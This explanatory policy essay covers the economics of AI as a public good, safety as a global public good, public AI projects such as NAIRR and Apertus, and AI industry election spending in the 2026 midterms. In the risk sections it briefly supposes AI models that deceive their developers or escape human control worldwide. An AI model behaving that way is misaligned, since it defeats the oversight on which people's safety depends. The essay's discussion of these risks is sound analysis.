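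Governments can turn some club goods into public goods, but they can't easily reverse the change. If a law forced a company to publish its model weights, people would keep their copies even if the next government repealed the law, so secrecy rules work only before publication.

A private good remains a private good in the economic sense even when people share it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides AI into five layers, starting with energy, and argues that communities could manage each as a commons under rules they set themselves. Universities might pool their chips this way, but they would still have to decide whose project runs first. The term "commons" fits electricity and water better, since data centres already compete with other users for them.

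### How public is a language model?

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies language models as "quasi-public goods" because many people can use a model at once but its owner can shut them out. Models also affect people who don't use them, for example by spreading knowledge or misinformation. The paper's index of "publicness" averages three scores from 0 to 1. Non-rivalry compares the model's capacity with its number of users, non-excludability measures how freely people can get and use the model, and net externalities weighs its benefits to non-users against its harms to them.

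| Model family | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta, open weights) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen (Alibaba, open weights) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Claude (Anthropic, closed) | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemini (Google, closed) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, closed) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Across three OpenAI models, the index fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019, whose weights OpenAI published, to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023, which it kept closed. The paper's theory is that a company closes its models when charging for access becomes worth more than the users, ideas and reputation that openness brings. OpenAI's history fits this theory, but the evidence covers only three models from one company. The estimated training cost also rose from $50,000 to $100 million over the same period, which would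 have given OpenAI a reason to charge for access regardless of its market position.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that publicness is hard to measure, that the ranking depends partly on their choice of equal weights, and that they set their simulation's parameters only roughly. They also assumed some of the scores, including the full marks for capacity given to four of the five model families. They report that the open models kept the top two places in over 95% of random changes to the weights. But Claude would overtake Qwen if non-rivalry counted for half of the index, a weight within the range they tried.

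A more basic problem is that the non-rivalry score penalizes models for being downloaded, even though downloading a file leaves no less of it for anyone else. Qwen got zero for user load because people had downloaded it 40 million times, compared with 5.1 million for Llama. With full marks on that item, Qwen's index would rise to 0.80 and Qwen would rank first. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about particular models, though the index usefully separates openness from benefit to the public.

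In a simulated AI market, subsidies for open models raised social welfare by 2.5%, while a tax on harmful side effects raised it by 11%. The exact figures depend on invented companies and users, but the result illustrates how models could become considerably more open without benefiting the public much more.

### Safety as a global public good

AI safety has a stronger claim to be a public good than AI models do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares it to a stable climate, which benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. A company that makes its models safer bears the cost itself but gets only part of the benefit, so markets will probably provide too little safety.

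Not all safety research depends on public money. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work also has commercial value, since customers want models that do what they ask. It recommends that governments specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Exploratory research probably needs the most help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that such research has large upfront costs and produces ideas that competitors can use. As one remedy, it considers requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they own, which would make them all contribute to joint safety research.

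One difficulty is that people disagree about which good they want to provide. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements from 2024. Leading Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice focused on technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration emphasised scientific understanding, a Chinese report emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body included institutions and infrastructure in poorer countries.

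Scientific understanding fits the economic definition of a public good well once researchers publish it. Infrastructure such as a data centre doesn't, because its capacity is limited and its owner can refuse access. There may be good reasons to build one in a poor country, but supporters who call it a public good are describing what they hope to do with it rather than its economic properties.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that treating safety as everyone's responsibility may make it easier for the few companies and states that create most of the danger to avoid blame. They suggest building on national rules, as countries did with nuclear and aviation safety, so that it stays clear who must do what.

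Safety research can also make AI more powerful. A method for understanding what happens inside a model might help a company control it, or help a rival build a stronger one. Governments may therefore keep such methods secret even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Some researchers think that monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities than work on alignment or reliability. If they are right, countries that distrust each other could start by sharing these three.

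Even when sharing safety discoveries is safe, companies that expect to give them all away have less reason to pay for the research. Poorer countries may object to safety rules that slow their development, especially when other countries created the danger. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries do more.

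### Who has a reason to pay?

A country's incentive to pay for a safety method also depends on how separate efforts combine, which the ten-country example leaves out by treating the method as something countries either buy or don't. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods that depend on the total effort, the lowest effort or the highest effort. If three AI labs contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the level that counts is 16 in the first case, 2 in the second and 9 in the third.

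| Type | What counts | Example in AI | Amount provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Total effort | A shared collection of safety tests | 16 |
| Weakest link | Lowest effort | Protecting equally dangerous models from theft | 2 |
| Best shot | Highest effort | Inventing a way to detect deceptive models | 9 |

Every contribution to a shared collection of tests helps, but each lab can rely on the others to contribute. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian found that, in a simple model, the participant with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. If more identical participants join, the total amount they provide stays the same, although the ideal amount rises because more people benefit.

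Free riding is pointless with weakest-link goods, because one lab's strong security can't make up for another's poor security. If three labs hold equally dangerous models, a thief will try the least protected lab. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that a company's safeguards against misuse give limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. In Varian's model, identical participants can reach the ideal level of effort voluntarily, but they can also get stuck at a low level because nobody gains from improving security if the others won't.

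When participants differ, the one that benefits least from protection relative to its cost determines how well everyone is protected, so the others may gain by helping it. Suppose better security would cost the weakest lab $10 million and be worth $4 million to it. If the upgrade is worth $8 million to each of the other two labs, they could pay the missing $6 million and still be better off. Rich countries could pay for basic safety monitoring in poor ones for the same reason.

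Best-shot goods are the most vulnerable to free riding, because only the best effort counts and everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to make it. Hirshleifer predicted that undersupply would be worst for these goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments.

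Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods when one country has enough at stake. His example is defence against asteroids, which one rich country could provide and would want even if nobody else paid. In the earlier example, a country that valued the safety method at $15 billion would pay the whole $12 billion itself. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this role in AI safety. But each power would still rather have the other pay.

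AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied Barrett's categories to superintelligent AI and classed technical safety as a best-shot good. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at solving the problem if they led development and weren't racing. But a safety method protects people only if developers use it, and a company in a hurry may leave out a method that uses a tenth of a model's computing power. So although inventing the method is a best-shot problem, getting every dangerous developer to adopt it is closer to a weakest-link problem. A government could get the method invented by funding one good laboratory, but it would need rules or agreements to get those developers to adopt it.

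Liability rules should also differ between summation and weakest-link goods. For summation goods, Varian finds that the law can produce the ideal level of effort if the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost has to pay for the harm to others. For weakest-link goods, it is better for courts to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Otherwise, a lab that expects compensation if the system fails might neglect its own security. A minimum security standard for every frontier company therefore makes more sense than relying on large damages against one of them.

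### A public bad that one developer can supply

Economists also speak of public bads, such as air pollution, which harm many people at once. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a public bad, and a single developer with a powerful enough model could create it without anyone else's consent.

Suppose a training run would earn its developer $10 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, would lose at most that much in the catastrophe, so its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion and it gains by going ahead. The remaining expected harm, at least $98.5 billion, falls on others and is the hazard externality. Samuelson's condition for public goods, applied in reverse, implies that AI development should stop when the expected harm to everyone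 from going further exceeds the benefit.

How developers' risks combine also matters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) presents a game in which two developers each decide whether to let their AI improve itself. A developer that does gains a benefit of 1 but exposes both developers to a harm of *r*. The table shows two cases.

| | Neither goes ahead | Only one does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
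| Risks add up, *r* = 0.75 | 0 each | 0.25 for it, −0.75 for the other | −0.5 each |
| Risks don't add up, *r* = 1.5 | 0 each | −0.5 for it, −1.5 for the other | −0.5 each |

If each developer adds to the total risk, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both go ahead. If a second developer adds no further risk, neither wants to start, but once one has gone ahead, the other might as well follow, since the danger is already there and following brings a benefit. Developers in this second case need trust more than penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's race model resembles the second case in one respect, because the danger in the model depends only on the more advanced firm.

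When the most reckless developer determines the danger, protection from catastrophe looks like a weakest-link good, one where everyone is only as safe as the least careful participant allows. The usual reason for optimism about such goods is that participants gain little by neglecting them, as when a lab saves some money through poor security. That reason doesn't apply to advanced AI, because a reckless developer might win the whole market.

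Barrett calls goods of this kind "mutual restraint" because countries provide them by not doing something. AI Impacts puts avoiding an AI race in this category, along with not seizing AI's benefits for one country. The main precedent is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no country has broken since 1945, even in wars against opponents that had none. That shows restraint is possible when governments understand the danger. But training a dangerous model is harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because a company can do it in an ordinary-looking data centre.

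People can sometimes pay to protect themselves from a public bad. CORE Econ notes that a vaccine made it possible to protect individuals from polio. In AI, a bank can pay for better defences against cyberattacks, but it can't buy protection from a model that has escaped human control worldwide. Governments should therefore expect more private spending on guarding against cyberattacks than on guarding against loss of control. Even for cyberattacks, organisations that can defend themselves may lose interest in paying to protect everyone else.

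### Should advanced AI be available to everyone?

The moral case for making AI available to everyone doesn't depend on whether it is a public, private or club good. A government can give away a private good, such as school meals, and a company can give away a club good while keeping the power to exclude people.

One argument for treating advanced AI as a public good is that the public helped to make it. Companies trained their models on books, websites and conversations that millions of people wrote, mostly without paying them. Stinckwich and colleagues describe concerns about "data extractivism", in which communities supply data while others build the systems and keep most of the gains. It seems unfair to charge people for a product made partly from their own work.

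However, training AI on writers' work doesn't take it away from them, and people who learn from public knowledge don't normally owe the public everything they produce. Companies also supplied the chips and engineering, so the public's contribution justifies at most a share. The public could receive that share as money instead of access, like the payments to authors in the Anthropic settlement. Because the training data came from all over the world, people in Kenya have as good a claim under this argument as people in California, so a tax whose proceeds went only to Americans wouldn't be enough.

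The argument from need is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. If AI becomes necessary for getting a job, seeing a doctor or dealing with officials, people without it will struggle to take part in ordinary life. This supports guaranteeing everyone access to a model good enough for those purposes, but not to the most powerful model available, because helping someone with a tax form doesn't require a system that can run a biology laboratory.

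Meeting people's need for AI also takes more than a free download. Stinckwich and colleagues found that people in countries less prepared for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open-source AI won't spread access by itself, because people also need public support for running and adapting models. The strongest objection to providing all this is the cost. A poor country might help its people more by spending the money on nurses, and people who base their case on need should accept that if it is true.

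Some people worry more about power than about need. A company or government that can shut others out of an essential technology can dictate terms to them. The temporary US restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how suddenly access can change. Open weights protect people against this, but competition between providers would also weaken each one's hold over its customers. Even with open weights, whoever owns the most chips still benefits most.

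The main objection to open access is that it can spread harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block someone who tries to use it to attack a hospital's computers, but it loses that ability once the weights are public. Supporters reply that openness also helps defenders and lets independent researchers find flaws. Whether the harms or the benefits are larger depends on the model.

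Suppose full release of a model would be worth $10 billion to its users, and free but supervised access would be worth $8 billion. Full release would be better only if it raised the chance of a $100 billion attack by less than two percentage points, because at two points the expected harm would equal the extra $2 billion in value. A model can therefore be safe to release this year while a much stronger one is not, and a general rule for or against open weights will be wrong about some models.

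The tension between openness and safety has already complicated a UN-backed effort to certify "digital public goods". These are open technologies that meet nine requirements, including an open licence, relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that avoids harm. By early 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance had verified 241 of them. But when Stinckwich and colleagues published their report in June, the Alliance had not formally recognised any AI system. It was still unclear how much training data developers must release and how they could show that a system does no harm.

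Supervised access would meet most people's needs without giving attackers the weights, but it leaves the provider in control. Releasing the weights openly reduces the provider's power but makes misuse harder to stop. People who call AI a public good and want everyone to have it may therefore disagree about policy, with those who fear poverty favouring supervised access and those who fear domination favouring open weights.

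## Can public institutions build and supply AI for everyone?

Public AI means models, computing power or data that are publicly funded or governed and open to general use. Its supporters want a public provider alongside existing companies, not a state takeover of them. A public body could give people AI through either supervised access or open weights.

### What the proposals ask for

*Public AI*, a white paper from a coalition that promotes the idea (Public AI Network, 2024), proposes that AI be free or sold at cost, that the public have ultimate control, and that funding be structured to stop private owners from later taking over what the public has paid for. The June 2026 United Nations University report by Stinckwich and colleagues is more modest and focuses more on poorer countries.

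| Layer | Public AI Network | Stinckwich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Public computing for researchers and small firms | Shared centres that also serve poorer countries, with help from development banks |
| Data | Public collections of expert data, perhaps held in trusts | Local-language and specialist data, funded as infrastructure |
| Models | Public models for others to build on | Computing power to develop, adapt and run open models |
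| Services | Public utilities that offer AI directly to consumers | Evidence that a system works locally before public services use it |

The consumer utility is the most ambitious of these proposals because one public body would run everything from the computers to the chatbot. The Public AI Network, which compares it to the BBC and the US Postal Service, found no existing example in 2024. The network suggests funding the separate layers first, which would make a utility cheaper to build later.

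Public developers also need a way to pay for running their models. Without public computing power, they can reach people only by releasing the weights. Hosting companies can then profit from the model while its developer still depends on grants. The Public AI Network gives the Swedish model GPT-SW3 as an example, and suggests charging users enough to cover costs, with discounts for disadvantaged groups.

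### Four public projects

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. The pilot connects researchers with computing power, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. NSF counts over 800 research projects so far. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These figures show that researchers want the service, but they don't measure the quality of the research.

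The federal pilot has computing power equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to California Compute, a campaign site for public computing. If 900 teams used it at once, each would get five or six chips. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't pay for research or new infrastructure. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over six years.

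CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. The state's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, set up a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design it. They must report on costs, funding, governance and who could use it by 1 January 2027, according to the law's text on CounselStack. The provision takes effect only if the state budgets money for it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported on 1 December that the consortium was preparing its assessment of the state's computing resources. CalCompute therefore has no users yet. Echelman's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that some California colleges are already setting up their own data centres and designing rivals to ChatGPT, while still working with commercial providers.

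Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built a model called Apertus and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) from more than 1,000 languages, leaving out websites that had opted out of AI training. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. The developers reported that Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but it was well behind the best closed models.

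The European Union's AI factories are centres that give start-ups, small firms and researchers time on public supercomputers, along with data and technical help. *California Compute* reports a budget of €7 billion for the EU's whole supercomputing programme from 2021 to 2027. The EU aimed to have 15 factories by 2026 and had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. Its planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

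Anthropic has $70 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due within twelve months, or about $190 million a day. At that rate, the multi-year budget of most of the public projects would last hours or days.

| Project | Budget | Time for Anthropic to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | About 4 hours |
| Apertus, final training run | About $11 million (rough estimate) | About 1½ hours |
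| Empire AI, a New York university consortium | $400 million | About 2 days |
| EU supercomputing, including AI factories | €7 billion over seven years | About 6 weeks |

The figure for Empire AI comes from a commentary in CalMatters (2025). The comparison somewhat understates public provision, because NAIRR also receives donated computing and Anthropic's bill includes the cost of running models for its customers. But it still shows that no public project could currently match a frontier company.

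### Does public AI have to reach the frontier?

The cost of training a useful model is a much smaller obstacle than the cost of serving everyone. Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10^24 operations, estimated at the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is below the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules for frontier developers. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. NAIRR's 5,000 chips could complete it in about five weeks if they were used for nothing else.

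A public provider could avoid the cost of training by downloading an open model, but it would still have to pay to run it. If serving one person costs $5 a month, serving 100 million people would cost $6 billion a year.

Ordinary needs, such as help with a tax form, don't require the most powerful model, so a public provider can meet them with an open model some months behind the frontier. But the provider has to keep improving its model, because a job applicant using an old model may lose out to one using a new model.

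A public model can also help people who never use it, by limiting what companies can charge. Suppose a customer values a frontier model at $30 a month and a public one at $18, and the public one costs $5 a month. The public model would leave the customer $13 better off, so the company can charge at most $17 before the customer switches. If the public model falls behind and is worth only $8 to the customer, the company can charge up to $27. In general, the highest price is *F − (P − c)*, where *F* and *P* are the values of the frontier and public models to the customer and *c* is the public model's price.

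Relying on other people's open models has its own risk, since a company can stop releasing them or a government can forbid their release. China's draft export rules could eventually block the release of some Chinese models that others build on. The ability to train a model like Apertus is fairly cheap insurance against such a cutoff.

Some work needs the newest models. A public bank or hospital may struggle to defend itself against AI-driven attacks if the attackers' model is six months more advanced than its own. Safety researchers also need to study dangerous abilities when they first appear, and an older model may not have them.

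### The national-security case

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, calls for the US government to own and operate cloud infrastructure, data and models. It also proposes regulating private AI companies like public utilities. For example, cloud providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law might bar any one company from combining chipmaking, cloud services and model development.

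The main argument for public AI is that a government would not depend on a contractor that might withhold a vital service over a political disagreement. Public employees who build models could also better judge whether contractors' products are worth the price. If a model turned out to have dangerous abilities, it might be better for accountable officials to discover them than for a company with a commercial interest.

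The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood disputes nearly all of this. He says the government can't realistically compete directly with the largest AI companies, because frontier models are too expensive and the best engineers earn far more than the government pays. He points out that the Energy Department and NSF have run successful supercomputers for decades with the help of contractors. He also doubts that public ownership would free AI from the influence of powerful people, since they influence governments too.

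Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical service over a disagreement with the government. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use is a partial example, but the Pentagon expected to replace Claude in its classified work within months. Competition between suppliers therefore gave the military much of the independence a public model would provide, at far lower cost. This would work less well if only one company had a good enough model, or if all the suppliers refused together.

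Security is a stronger reason for governments to invest in public expertise and testing than to build a frontier model. A government that wants to examine dangerous models can require companies to give its researchers access, which costs much less than training its own. But it needs staff and computers good enough to use that access, and these are worth paying for even if it never trains a model.

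### Why legislatures underfund it

Since 2023, Congress has been trying to make NAIRR permanent through the CREATE AI Act. Senator Todd Young supports it as a way to stay ahead of China, while Senator Cory Booker says it would keep a few large companies from shaping AI research alone, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0.

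Unanimous agreement was easy because the bill doesn't name a sum. The House Science Committee's June text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), relies on contributions from agencies and outside partners, and allows fees beyond a free tier. At the same meeting, a member withdrew an amendment to another bill. That amendment would have raised authorised funding for the federal AI testing centre to $100 million. Politicians can take credit as soon as they create a programme, but funding it means cutting other spending, borrowing or raising taxes.

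CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) explains that even computing researchers have doubts, because NSF would have to run NAIRR from its existing budget if Congress passed the bill without new money. The task force's estimate is about $430 million a year, or 5% of the $8.75 billion Congress gave NSF for 2026. The White House has asked for only about $4.0 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, and NAIRR would take 11% of that. Scientists would notice at once if they lost grants to pay for NAIRR, but the people who would benefit from future discoveries don't know that they would.

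The bill's backers include technology trade groups, such as the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, and some universities, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*. The trade groups' support makes commercial sense because NAIRR would serve mainly researchers, educators and students. It would take few paying customers from AI companies and could introduce future customers to their products. Companies would have much more reason to oppose a free public chatbot for everyone. For now, company opposition seems to be a smaller obstacle to NAIRR than the fact that no powerful politician will lose an election over its budget.

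A small, popular programme can also become a bargaining chip. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish NAIRR and override state AI laws. Legislators who want public computing would have to accept preemption to get it. The CREATE AI Act itself will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of December.

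### Who would control a public provider?

Suppliers could gain influence over public AI by paying for it. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). A research team that relies on a company's donated computing may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about that company's models, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to another project, to build open models for science. Nvidia benefits if researchers build their tools around its chips.

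Stinckwich and colleagues recommend open standards, contracts that protect data and model weights, and software that users can move to another supplier. California's law requires CalCompute to have a fully owned platform, which would make it harder for a cloud company to dictate terms. But the law lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, and the platform would still need chips from an outside supplier.

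The government in power could interfere too. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. An administration that can cancel research grants could also deny computing time to researchers it dislikes, or press a public chatbot to favour its views. NAIRR has been fairly resilient, since its pilot continued after Trump revoked the Biden order that launched it.

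Independent reviewers could decide who gets computing time under published criteria, as Stinckwich and colleagues suggest. A public chatbot would need stronger protection from politicians, because millions of people might rely on it for political information. The BBC has a charter that lasts about ten years and gets most of its money from a licence fee, so ministers can't simply cut its budget after a critical broadcast. A similar arrangement could protect public AI, but voters would also find it harder to change a provider that served them badly.

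## Do elections carry voters' views on AI into decisions?

Elections can turn public opinion on AI into law only if voters want a policy, care enough about it to vote on it, and know which candidates would enact it, and if the winners then pass it. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a good test because most voters had a view on AI and both sides of the AI industry had spent heavily on campaigns.

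### What voters think, and how much they care

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

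*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is politicians' favourite argument against regulating AI.

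Other American polls have had similar results. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. When Anthropic announced its first large political donation in February, it cited a poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Anthropic had a reason to pick a favourable poll, but the result is close to AP-NORC's.

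People in most other countries seem less worried than Americans. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025 and found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Pew asked about daily life rather than the speed of development, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with AP-NORC's.

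All of these polls measure the direction of opinion. They provide much less information about salience, which is how much an issue affects the way people vote. Even asking people how important an issue is measures salience only weakly, because they can call every issue very important without having to choose between AI and the price of food.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the super PACs' ads often didn't mention AI. Industry groups might avoid the subject because the industry is unpopular. But groups that want stricter AI rules, which most voters support, also ran ads that left AI out, presumably because they thought other subjects would win more votes.

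A politician can ignore a majority's view on AI if few of those voters would change their vote over it. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a district and 64% of them, or 128,000, think AI is moving too fast. Their representative can support a looser AI rule and receive industry advertising that brings in 3,000 votes. If 1% of the 128,000 would stop voting for the representative over the rule, the representative loses 1,280 votes, fewer than the advertising brings in. If 5% would, the representative loses 6,400 votes, and supporting the rule is a net loss.

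In general, siding with the industry loses a politician votes on net only if *sN > m*, where *N* is the number of voters who disagree, *s* is the share of them who would switch over the issue, and *m* is the number of votes the industry's money can bring in. In this example, *s* has to exceed about 2.3%. An organised group can therefore win without changing anyone's mind about AI, as long as very few people vote on the issue. This is how Olson's concentrated interests usually beat diffuse ones.

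Voters who do care about AI may still not know whom to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but a voter can disapprove of Trump without knowing which candidate for Congress would support a particular law.

### Two networks of AI money

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Two networks dominated, and each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

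| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic (with restrictions), Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
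| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That figure comes from a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Other published totals range from $44 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things:

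- The $250 million in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes the cryptocurrency industry. White puts crypto's share at $170 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), which leaves about $80 million for AI.
- CNBC (2026) reported in July that the two biggest groups had raised more than $200 million, by their own account, and had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June.
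- Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. Some of it went to nonprofits that spend much of their money on things other than elections.
- Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, gives $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent in federal races by mid-August, from an earlier version of White's tracker.
- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million, which covers only the two main networks and only the primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

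The $79 million is the best figure for what AI groups spent to influence who sits in Congress. It leaves out lobbying, state races and money the groups raised but didn't spend.

More than 40% of the networks' primary spending went to a single contest, in which Alex Bores sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. A Bloomberg report, summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), gives more than $29 million for both sides, perhaps because that figure includes other groups.

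Bores lost in June, although the side supporting stricter rules had spent almost twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. That looks like a poor use of money if its aim was to change one vote in Congress.

It makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, pioneered this method in 2024 by building a large fund and conspicuously punishing a few opponents. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms, enough for only two more campaigns of the same size, but a state legislator considering an AI bill can't know who the next target will be.

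The contest also drew attention to AI, which hurts a group that benefits when voters don't think about the subject. Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future became more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

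Voters would have struggled to work out the purpose of Leading the Future's spending. Its money funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Sledge's reporting, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Candidates can easily learn who paid for ads that help them, but if voters can't, they have little chance of punishing a candidate who does the funder a favour in return.

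### What Anthropic's donations could pay for

Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to Public First's super PACs. The company did not fund the super PACs directly, though journalists often describe Public First as Anthropic's answer to Leading the Future. Such a nonprofit can campaign on issues and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local.

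The public didn't learn of this limit until April. Many news outlets had reported that the February gift would pay for election ads, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the limit after a journalist asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, since politicians and other donors thought it had a very rich company behind its campaigns.

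Policy education can look a lot like campaigning. In one ad, Public First Action said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him in support of AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under tax rules. Anthropic's money could pay for such an ad, but not for one asking people to vote for Gottheimer.

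Campaign filings show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. That money could have come from donors other than Anthropic. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that was from Anthropic. But if Anthropic paid for educational work that other donors would have funded without it, its gift still freed some of their money for elections.

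Anthropic's staff could give to super PACs without this restriction. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei donated $1 million of his own money. Gifts from five colleagues brought the total to more than $2.2 million.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. The AI industry's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including money spent on the primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

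Supporters of stricter rules had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican through his primary, but he lost in November. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

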